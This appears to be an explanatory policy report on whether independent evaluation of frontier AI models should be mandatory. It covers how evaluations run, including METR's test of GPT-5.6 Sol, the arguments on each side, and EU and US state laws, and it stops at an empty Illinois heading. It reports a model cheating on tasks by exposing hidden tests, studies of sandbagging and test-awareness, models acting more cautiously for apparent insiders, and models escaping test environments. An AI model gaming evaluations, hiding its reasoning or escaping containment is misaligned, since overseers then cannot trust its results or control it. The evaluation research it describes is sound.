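# Mandatory independent evaluation of general-purpose AI models: who should assess them and whether the records can be trusted

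## What an independent evaluation is and how one is carried out

A general-purpose AI model is trained on broad data and can perform many different tasks, from drafting letters to writing software. The term comes from the European Union's AI Act. The company that trains the model and makes it available is the developer, or in EU law the "provider". Frontier models are those at or near the highest capability of their time. Legislators often define them by the computing power used in training. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define them by performance and include any general-purpose model no more than a year behind the best, because they think capability bears more directly on risk than computing power does.

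An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards can prevent it from doing. In the simplest kind, a program puts a list of questions to the model and counts the right answers. Many tests of frontier models now give the model a computer, some tools and a task that would take a skilled person hours. An audit is a broader check of a developer's claims and practices against a standard, and may use evaluations as part of its evidence. For example, an evaluation might measure how well a model answers questions about culturing a virus, while an audit might establish whether the developer runs the filter it claims to use for such questions, and who can switch it off.

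Developers publish safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework sets out which risks the developer tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. In the usual procedure, as described by the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, the developer first tests whether the model crosses a capability threshold, such as being able to give substantial help to someone building a biological or chemical weapon. If it does, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A system card, usually published when the model is released, reports test results and safeguards. It often mentions outside evaluations but can give little detail about the methods behind the results, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

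### The model, the product and the organisation

An outside body can examine the model, the product built on it, or the organisation that makes both, and a good result for one does not carry over to the others.

The model is the trained network alone, while the product that customers use also includes standing instructions, tools, settings and filters. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), whose working group on biological evaluations is trying to make results comparable, counts all of these as part of the system that a result describes. OpenAI (2026) has explained that some cyber evaluations deliberately run with lowered safeguards because the tester wants to know the model's underlying ability. A high score on such a test does not prove that the public product will help an attacker, and a reassuring test of the product reveals little about what a thief could do with a stolen copy of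 the model.

Assessing the organisation means examining how it protects the model, how its own staff use unreleased versions, and who decides that something is safe enough to release. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for testing one component and drawing a conclusion about the whole company's risk. They point out that a model can do harm before any customer has used it. Their survey of practice up to December 2025 found that outside assessors concentrated on technical systems, often on the model alone, and rarely examined safety culture or controls across a whole platform.

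### First, second and third parties

First-party testing is done by the developer and remains the norm. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) quotes Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, telling a 2024 workshop that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Second-party testing is done by a contractor who works to the developer's brief, or by a customer who wants to know what it is buying. Third-party testing is done by a body with no stake in the result.

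The industry uses "third-party" more loosely than that. The Frontier Model Forum applies the term to three activities. An outsider may confirm the developer's work by re-running its tests or checking its reasoning. An outsider may instead apply its own methods, which is probably closest to what the public imagines. Or an outsider may supply skills the developer's staff lack by designing tests for internal use, which is effectively second-party work.

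OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a similar range: independent evaluations, reviews of method, and sessions in which specialists try the model on problems from their own field and fill in a survey. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, it wanted to know how dangerous the model could become if an attacker retrained it. OpenAI ran that experiment itself, since few outsiders have the infrastructure, and asked outside assessors to criticise the methods and results. Their criticism led to changes in the procedure. "Externally assessed" can therefore mean either that outsiders ran the tests or that they reviewed tests the developer ran, and a reader of a system card has to look closely to see which happened.

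Assessors who are third parties in the strict sense are rare. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and no payment depends on the findings. Excerpts from its contracts call the assessor "Supplier".

### One evaluation from start to finish

METR, a nonprofit that measures the length and difficulty of the tasks AI systems can complete, published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR, 2026). The report is a good example because it is short and describes the evaluation's terms with unusual openness.

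The work began when METR signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, under which OpenAI would review and approve the published text. At this stage the developer decides nearly everything, including whether to invite an evaluator, which one, and for how long. Time is often the tightest constraint. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluation group, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, had agreed with OpenAI on five business days to assess GPT-6 Astra but received four, so it cut the scope of its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several assessors have adopted, states that 20 business days or more are often necessary.

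METR next needed access to a version of the model, which is again up to the developer to grant. OpenAI gave it the final checkpoint, which is the saved state of the model at the end of training, and a "railfree" version, which the name suggests lacks the usual restraints. Assessors want the second kind because a model that refuses a dangerous task may still be able to do it. METR could also read the raw chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. It had all this access through an API, a remote connection to the developer's own computers. Not every assessor sees the final version. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which grades developers on safety, records a case in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested an early snapshot.

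METR, as the assessor, chose the tests. It used its existing suite of software tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, which allows comparison with earlier models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, recommends in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that evaluators write down why they are testing and exactly what they mean to measure before looking for a test. They should then check whether leading models already score so high that the test no longer separates them, and whether the questions have leaked into training data.

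The evaluator and the developer share control over the prompts and the harness, which is the software that presents tasks to the model, gives it tools and collects its answers. METR's reported findings on cheating came from its own harness, a simple one called ReAct, but OpenAI had also sent it a setup guide for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks anyone who measures the capabilities of the company's models to run at least a baseline through Codex. This is reasonable because a bare interface can understate what a model can do for a real user, but it also gives the developer some influence over how its own models are measured.

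When METR ran the tasks, it caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating. In one task, the model hid exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had run on that harness. METR adds that the prompts and the wording of the task instructions can influence how often a model cheats.

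That made scoring the decisive step. METR's headline measure is the 50% time horizon: the length of task, in the time a human would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. To find it METR fits a curve of success against task length and reads off the point where the curve crosses one half. The suite contains few very long tasks, so relabelling a handful of results at that end can drag the crossing point a long way. Three treatments of the same runs gave three answers:

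| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | none reported |

The highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest, and they differ only because of a rule the assessor chose. METR declined to treat any of the three as a robust measurement. It still concluded, from the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. The conclusion may well be right, but it is less independent than the word "external" suggests, because part of the evidence came from the company being assessed.

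METR then drafted its report and OpenAI reviewed it. METR says both sides understood informally that the review was for confidential material, and that METR did not change any conclusions or soften any wording as a result. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the exercise as "robust formal oversight". SecureBio also shows developers its reports in advance so that they can identify confidential business information, but states that they have no authority to redact unfavourable findings. The contract excerpts that OpenAI has published require its written approval before any publication that draws on an unreleased model. The two rules seem likely to conflict in a dispute.

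Evaluators can publish their findings themselves, or the developer can report them in its system card. METR put its report on its own website. Where disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's so that nobody takes its findings out of context. The developer decides what goes into the system card. The Future of Life Institute notes that in the early-snapshot case, the company wrote its own summary of the evaluators' key findings.

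The developer alone decides whether to release a model. The METR report did not oblige OpenAI to delay or change anything. The US government also examines some models before release, but developers take part voluntarily. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House declined in August 2026 to publish the framework the government uses.

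### Why one model can earn different scores

A score belongs to a model under particular conditions, and small changes in those conditions can change it substantially. The most obvious condition is the prompt. An instruction that suits one model may confuse another, so the evaluator has to choose between identical prompts, which make comparison fair, and prompts tuned to each model, which draw out its best performance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says the choice should depend on the purpose of the test and asks evaluators to document every adjustment. Tools also affect the score. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long simulated cyberattacks when the harness condensed earlier work to keep the relevant parts in view. Limits on time and computation matter as well. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the limit in its own cyber tests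 from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the new limit. A test that stops while performance is still rising gives only a lower bound on the model's ability, and an assessor with four days will tend to stop early.

A model's awareness that it is being tested is a harder problem, because a larger budget doesn't remove it. A model might underperform on purpose if it expects a high score to delay its release, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, built a scenario in which GPT-5.5 could see that high scores might block its deployment or lead its developer to remove the ability being tested. OpenAI reports that the model still answered correctly. However, in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised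 an alignment test, against none in the comparison cases. If a model suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it behaves at other times.

Apollo found that its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mentioned being tested far less often, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The model may have recognized tests less often, or it may have recognized them without writing that down. METR read the model's raw reasoning and found substantial awareness of its situation, which counts against the first explanation. METR also argues that a future model with fewer visible faults could be more worrying, since it might have learned to hide them, and that a pre-release test cannot rule this out without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

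Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks to pursue goals beyond the task itself. He also said it is very difficult to know whether results hold outside test settings.

Few people who rely on an evaluation will see the runs. They see a number and a few paragraphs, produced on terms that the developer largely set and with a scoring rule that could have been different. Whether they should believe the result depends on whether they can trust both the assessor and the record.

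## The case for a legal requirement and the case against it

OpenAI set most of the terms on which METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol. A legal requirement would let a legislature or regulator set some of those terms. But outside evaluation already happens without a requirement, so supporters of one need to show both that evaluation is useful and that developers will avoid it, or allow only a limited version, unless the law requires it.

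A law could make developers publish their own test results, protect researchers who test models without an invitation, or make developers submit to an outside assessor. The last is what most people now mean by mandatory evaluation, but several popular arguments for it are better arguments for publication or for protecting researchers.

### Reasons for having outsiders test models

The most common argument for requiring independent evaluation is that a developer gains financially if it can release a model on schedule with a clean report. Whoever runs an evaluation makes choices that affect the result, and people with a stake in the result tend to choose in their own favour, often without noticing, so someone without a stake should run it. Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, made this case while the EU was drafting its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI,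 and cited the scandals at Enron, Wirecard and Boeing.

The premise about choices is sound, since METR's scoring rule alone could change its headline figure for GPT-5.6 Sol more than twentyfold. The scandals are weaker support for a legal requirement, because Enron and Wirecard both had outside auditors, as the law required, and those auditors approved false accounts for years. A legal duty to hire an outside evaluator will not remove the conflict of interest if the evaluator depends on the client's goodwill.

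To support compulsion, the argument must also assume that the developers with the most to hide will be the ones to turn assessors away. That is plausible, because a voluntary scheme imposes nothing on a company that stays out of it. In Britain, developers assured a committee of MPs that they would not release unsafe models. The evidence also showed that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

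Outsiders may also notice faults that insiders miss. People can use a general-purpose model in far more ways than its developer can think of, and the developer's staff are few and tend to resemble one another, so a larger and more varied group should find more faults. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written after Governor Gavin Newsom asked for advice on governing AI. They note that thousands of people are willing to look for risks, far more than any company employs or hires to do so. They also point out that the people most harmed by AI often come from different backgrounds and countries than the people who build it.

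There is some evidence that a developer's own testers see unrepresentative behaviour from a model. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who appears to be talking to them. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the researchers kept the tasks the same and varied the identity presented to the model. When that identity was an employee of an AI company, the answers tended to be more cautious and the reasoning longer and more critical. The effects were small on average, but they mean that the developer's staff may see more cautious behaviour than the public does. An outside assessor whom the model recognises could have the same problem.

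Even so, the argument from blind spots gives little support to a legal requirement that one hired firm evaluate each model, because a single firm, even an independent one, cannot supply thousands of varied testers. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) makes three proposals, none of which is compulsory evaluation. The first is standard forms and rules for reporting flaws. The second is for developers to run disclosure programmes, with legal protection for the researchers who take part, modelled on the bug bounties that software companies pay to people who report security holes. The third is a better system for passing reports to every company affected, because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others.

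Researchers need legal protection because many developers' terms of service prohibit safety research, so a researcher who finds a flaw risks being banned or sued. Bommasani and colleagues report that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for a safe harbour. A law granting one would limit developers' ability to ban or sue researchers, but would not require developers to commission evaluations.

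### Reasons for making evaluation compulsory

Much of the evidence about a model's risks exists only inside the company that built it, so outsiders usually cannot check the company's safety claims unless it agrees or the law gives them access. Bommasani and colleagues compare AI to the energy industry, where companies did not fully share with policymakers what they knew about their products' effect on the climate. They think independent risk assessment could have supplied the missing evidence. Nobody can test that claim about the past, but companies in both industries do have information that outsiders lack.

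The British Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers to access models and the lack of independent verification as separate gaps. Separating them seems right, because a regulator could have the power to demand evidence and use it only when it doubted a developer's claim, without ordering an evaluation of every model. The argument from confidentiality supports this power more strongly than it supports routine evaluation.

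Competition is a stronger reason than blind spots for a legal requirement, because it creates a problem that a well-meaning developer cannot fix alone. Testing takes time, and being first to market is profitable. A developer that tests for an extra month while its rivals do not will fall behind, so each developer has a reason to cut testing short even if all of them would prefer to test longer. A rule that binds all of them removes that disadvantage.

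SecureBio's four days with GPT-6 Astra are consistent with the premise that evaluators have too little time, and Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that he expects the shortage to get worse. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, said that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants the law to require third-party evaluation and to specify how extensive it must be. The second requirement is essential because SecureBio's four days would comply with a law that set no minimum time. One bill in the US Congress would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

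A mandate also applies only within its jurisdiction, so it can slow a domestic developer without slowing a foreign rival. President Trump has used the same reasoning against slowing AI development, saying that the United States cannot let China take the lead. This objection is weaker against a law that covers every model sold in a large market, wherever the developer is based, than against one that covers only domestic companies.

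### The late Gemini 2.5 Pro model card

The remaining argument for a legal requirement is that voluntary promises lapse. Developers promise to be open when it is easy, but openness becomes harder as a release approaches, and nobody can penalise them for breaking the promise. Supporters of this argument conclude that only an enforceable duty will keep developers open, and they often cite Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025.

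At the White House in July 2023, Google promised to publish a report, including safety evaluations, on every major public release more powerful than the state of the art at the time. It made similar commitments under a G7 code that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that a spokesperson told them on 2 April that Google had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that a report was "forthcoming". They found still no model card on 9 April, about two weeks after the launch. Google did not answer when they asked whether it had given the model to the British or American government institutes for testing. OpenAI, too, had published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after release, and critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 short and lacking in detail.

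Google did eventually publish a card, so it fulfilled its promise late. The delay still shows that a company could miss a public commitment in 2025 with few consequences. It is weaker evidence for compulsory outside evaluation, because the commitment Google missed was about publishing on time.

California has since made that promise a legal duty. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large frontier developers to disclose the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments before deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. The maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million, which is not much for a company of Google's size. Developers must also describe how they use third parties, but they can choose whether to use them.

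Promises about outside evaluation are newer. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord under which each company should have an independent external auditor or evaluator check its controls. The accord has no penalties and names no agency to supervise it, according to the National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. After a meeting on 3 December the companies committed to hiring an external auditor by the end of the month, according to a White House statement quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). If they meet that deadline and the auditors do serious work, the argument from broken promises will be somewhat weaker.

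A coalition of advocacy groups had already objected, in a letter to the Senate dated 16 September and published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". This objection applies even when companies keep their word, because a company can hire an auditor as promised and still choose one with a narrow remit.

### Whether the tests can bear legal weight

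Opponents of a mandate can argue that findings should be reliable before the law attaches consequences to them, and the science of evaluation may not be ready for that. Anka Reuel, who researches AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people don't yet know how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. As tests widen from a model to a system to several interacting agents, she said, more sources of variation affect the result: "It's a mess." Alex Mallen doubts whether results hold outside the test setting, and Dan Selsam of OpenAI has said that researchers are losing the ability to test models in conditions where the models believe nobody is watching.

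Reuel and Mallen did not offer these remarks as reasons to oppose a mandate, though an opponent could cite them as strong evidence. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, who also chairs the industry group AI Evaluator Forum, replied that evaluations are still among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models. Developers also rely on the same imperfect tests when they decide whether to release a model, and leaving the testing to them does not improve the science.

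The objection is a strong one against a law that depends on a single score. If a statute had set a limit on the time horizon METR measures, whether GPT-5.6 Sol passed might have depended on how METR treated cheating. A law that required an outside examination and a published account of it would rely much less on the science than one that required models to pass.

Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, said in December 2026 that lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit would measure and which standards it would apply (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He suggested borrowing from established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Soder and Oueslati ask why AI models should escape outside assessment when EU law requires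 it for syringes and boilers. Their comparison is weak on the point Schruers raises, because a boiler inspector knows what pressure the boiler must withstand, while nobody has agreed on the equivalent for a general-purpose model.

Soder and Oueslati offer a better comparison, the EU's Digital Services Act. It requires very large online platforms to undergo an outside audit every year, even though the business of auditing them was new when legislators passed it. California's SB 813 takes a middle course. Under the bill, a state commission would write and publish the assessment standards, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Schruers's demand is therefore a good reason to write standards before penalties start.

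### False security and minimal compliance

Newsom raised a different worry in September 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, which would have required safety checks before deployment, a means of shutting models down, and annual third-party audits. Mondaq quotes his explanation that the bill did not consider whether a system "is deployed in high-risk environments" and so "could give the public a false sense of security". He objected mainly to which systems the bill singled out, but the worry also applies to audits, because people may take "independently tested" to mean "safe". Bommasani and colleagues, experts who advised him after the veto, similarly write that people may interpret evaluations before deployment as assurances of safety.

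Newsom's position has since changed considerably. He signed SB 53 in 2025, and on 18 November 2026 he released recommendations that would require companies to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) links the change to recent incidents in which AI models escaped test environments and attacked outside platforms. Politics may also have contributed. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) describes him as a likely presidential contender with a mixed record on AI regulation. The recommendations will not be binding without legislation.

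His change of mind does not answer his earlier objection. A better answer is to require the assessor to publish the limits of its work alongside the result, as SecureBio did voluntarily. Experts who read that disclosure will not trust the assessment too much, but customers who see only the words "externally assessed" still might. A mandate would therefore also need rules about how developers may advertise a favourable result.

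Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues concluded in guidelines for policymakers that organisations are more likely to do the minimum when they arrange an assessment simply to meet a legal requirement. He says in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that this can make it harder for assessors to win the cooperation they need for deeper changes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California State Assembly member who has written legislation on AI auditors, says in the same article that companies may also use testing as a performance to reassure the public. She thinks strong legal requirements can prevent that.

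They may both be right, about different companies. Under a mandate, a developer that welcomes assessors may become more guarded once its lawyers manage the relationship, while one that has never let assessors in would have to do at least the minimum. Whether a mandate helps overall therefore depends on how many developers of each kind there are and how demanding the minimum is.

California's November recommendations try to raise the minimum by regulating the assessors. The state would license them and could revoke the licence of one that lacked independence or technical skill, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. That gives assessors a reason to do more than check for formal compliance, but O'Shaughnessy's point about cooperation still applies, because even a well-designed law cannot make a developer's engineers speak frankly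 to them.

### Too few assessors, secrets and cost

A mandate also needs people to carry it out. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that the companies' 2026 pledges relied on a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs to match the development team's expertise in every role. By that standard, hardly any existing group could audit a frontier developer alone. Josh Gottheimer, the congressman behind the NSA bill, also thinks outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government review. He concludes that the government should do the reviewing, so he objects to relying on private assessors, not to making review compulsory.

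Soder and Oueslati reply that a mandate would create assessors, because new organisations will enter the market once they can count on demand. To cover the early years, they propose requiring assessment by default and exempting a developer that cannot find a qualified assessor after a four-week search. The exemption would stop a shortage of assessors from blocking every release, but it would also reward developers for searching badly unless a regulator checked the search. Demand alone does not train specialists quickly, so early exemptions could be common. Soder and Oueslati also call for grants and public funding, which suggests that they do not expect the market to supply enough assessors by itself.

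Mandatory evaluation could also put trade secrets and security at risk. An assessor may see how a developer builds its models, and access to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would give thieves another way to steal them. Bommasani and colleagues answer that the industry has not reached the point where more openness requires giving up something else. A developer could publish what its competitors already know and give sensitive material to a government that can keep it safe. Before telling the public about a specific vulnerability, researchers could report it to those who can fix it.

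These replies deal with publication better than with access. Remote access like METR's solves part of the access problem, because the assessor doesn't need a copy of the weights. Some assessments will need more than that, and for those the risk of theft or leaks is a real drawback of a mandate. That risk is a reason to impose security requirements on assessors, and perhaps to keep the most sensitive work in government laboratories.

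In the United States, forcing a company to disclose information may conflict with its right to free speech. Bommasani and colleagues explain that courts are more likely to uphold a duty to disclose if the information is factual and uncontroversial and the burden is not excessive. A rule requiring a developer to publish test results would therefore probably be easier to defend in court than one requiring it to publish an assessor's opinion that its model is dangerous.

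Industry groups object most strongly to the cost. Schruers warned that inconsistent state requirements fall most heavily on smaller businesses, some of which might withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult. A single national mandate would address much of that complaint. Schruers's association estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including some $561 billion in extra tax revenue as AI spreads faster. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it gives almost no indication of what an evaluation would cost.

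Thresholds can exempt small firms entirely. The heaviest duties in SB 53 apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Soder and Oueslati argue that a mandate would even benefit small firms. A car maker can demand certificates from its suppliers, but a start-up that builds on a large developer's model must accept it as offered or go without, and it could learn something about what it is buying from independent results. They call the cost of assessment minimal next to the millions or billions that large developers spend on training, though they give no figure. Mid-sized firms are probably most at risk, since they may be big enough to cross a threshold but too small to employ a compliance department.

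### The voluntary alternative and the industry's position

Some critics of a mandate support voluntary outside audits. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* praises the White House accord because companies may choose their own auditor and the auditor needs no government licence. It argues that this avoids the usual faults of licensing and of rules written before anyone understands the technology. A voluntary audit can still find a faulty process before it does harm and, if something does go wrong, help a court tell recklessness from an honest accident. The institute adds that the Federal Trade Commission might punish companies that break their public promises, but concedes that a voluntary scheme may not last.

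This is probably the best case against a mandate, because it accepts everything that the arguments about conflicts of interest and blind spots prove. Its weakness is that the commission can enforce only what a company has promised, and a company can make a vague promise or none at all. Relying on promises also doesn't solve the competition problem, since a company that buys a thorough audit still loses time to one that buys a quick one.

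Not all developers oppose a legal requirement. In 2025 industry representatives opposed the proposal for mandatory outside assessment in the EU's Code of Practice, which Soder and Oueslati called arguably the most contentious measure in the drafting. By September 2026 OpenAI was supporting the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would require third-party reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an industry body to test advanced models before deployment. The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modelled it on the self-regulating body of American stockbrokers.

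This support may also be self-interested. Large developers can afford assessments that smaller rivals cannot. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also have barred states from adding their own audit duties, although one of its sponsors proposed in November to preserve stricter state laws. A company could sincerely want outside testing and still prefer one federal rule to several tougher state ones.

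### What the public and experts have said

In spring 2026, roughly three out of four Californians said the government should require testing of advanced AI models, according to a Carnegie Endowment survey cited by Jefferson Public Radio. The station's article doesn't give the wording of the question or the sample size. As described, the result supports mandatory testing more clearly than independent testing, because respondents may have been content for developers to test their own models.

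Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier survey, from 2023, of how 1,500 Californians felt about generative AI, which produces text and images. In it, 31% were worried and 17% pessimistic, while 27% were optimistic and 11% excited. The public was divided, but we can't tell from these answers what rules people wanted.

Evidence of expert opinion comes mostly from letters and panels, which record who agreed but not how many declined. In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in favour of standards for independent evaluators. They asked companies to give several evaluation groups the same access as the companies' own safety staff, and to let evaluators keep full editorial control. As reported, they supported better outside evaluation but did not call for a legal duty. Some signatories earn their living from evaluations. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer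 of the National Security Agency, goes further. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*, he treats voluntary commitments as a start and calls for enforceable standards with independent oversight.

Popularity is a better guide to whether a mandate can pass than to whether it would work. The United States began requiring seat belts in new cars in 1968, but a 1984 *Washington Post* poll found that 65% of Americans opposed laws requiring people to wear them.

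## What the law requires at the end of 2026

At the end of 2026, neither EU law nor the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois require an outside body to test every frontier model before release. The EU requires developers to evaluate their most capable models but lets them do so themselves. A voluntary EU code adds outside evaluators, with two exceptions. Illinois is the first American state to require developers to hire an outside auditor, starting in 2028, but that auditor will check whether a developer followed its own safety framework rather than test the model. California has decided who may conduct audits but has not yet decided whether to require them.

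| Law or code | Who it covers | What triggers the duty | Must an outsider assess? | Start | Maximum sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> training operations | Offering such a model in the EU | No, but the Commission may evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so | Duties: 2 August 2025. Enforcement: 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
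| EU Code of Practice | Developers that signed its safety chapter | Releasing such a model | Yes, with two exceptions | Published July 2025 | None of its own |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $500 million in annual revenue | Each year of operation | Yes, an audit of compliance with the safety framework | Audits: 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
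| California SB 53 | Same thresholds for the heaviest duties | Releasing a new or substantially modified model; a serious incident | No | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| California SB 813 | Assessors that want state designation | Applying for it | No | Criteria due 1 May 2027 | Loss of designation |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone selling or conducting a covered AI audit | Offering or conducting one | No | Registry due 1 December 2027; registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 | Removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General |
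| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds as Illinois | Releasing a model; a serious incident | No | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### The European Union

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU market. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations poses this risk, and the Commission can designate others. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The EU threshold is a tenth of the American one and has no revenue test, so the Act covers smaller developers and less powerful models. It applies to models on the EU market wherever the developer is based.

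Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate their models with up-to-date methods, and to carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The article does not specify who should do either. Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions internal testing and independent external testing as alternatives. A developer can therefore meet the duty with its own staff.

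Article 92 allows the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, to evaluate a model itself. It may do so when the developer's documents are not enough to establish whether the developer has complied, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission may appoint outside experts and may demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. If the Commission finds a serious problem, it may use Article 93 to require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

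This is close to the reserve power that British MPs found the UK lacks. A developer that refuses access risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks the evaluation duty. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a 3% fine would be $600 million, 200 times the most that Illinois can impose for a single violation. The Commission could not use these powers until 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

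The clause on outside evaluators is in the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Developers that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, and others have to show it some other way. When the Code opened for signature, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Meta must still comply with Article 55, but not with the Code's clause on outside evaluators.

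Under the safety chapter, qualified independent evaluators must test a model in addition to the developer's own staff, unless one of two exceptions applies. The first covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. The developer must show that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks and that no known difference between the two would raise the risk. A new flagship should rarely qualify, because developers release flagships to offer greater capability, but a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model often would. The developer makes this comparison itself, so the exception depends on the kind of self-assessment that outside evaluation is supposed to check.

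The other exception applies when a developer has looked for a qualified evaluator early enough and found none. As an example of an adequate search, the Code gives a public call open for 20 business days, the same four weeks Soder and Oueslati had proposed. A developer that finds nobody must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but it may still release the model.

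The third draft of the Code, from March 2025, called for independent outside assessments of systemic risk, including model evaluations, before a developer put a model on the market. The final text calls only for outside model evaluations. Under the draft, an assessor could have examined whether the developer's reasoning from test results to a release decision was sound. Under the final Code, the developer shares that reasoning only with the regulator, and the outside assessor supplies some of the evidence. Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessors already concentrated on the model and neglected the organisation, so the change codified existing practice more than it extended it.

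### Illinois

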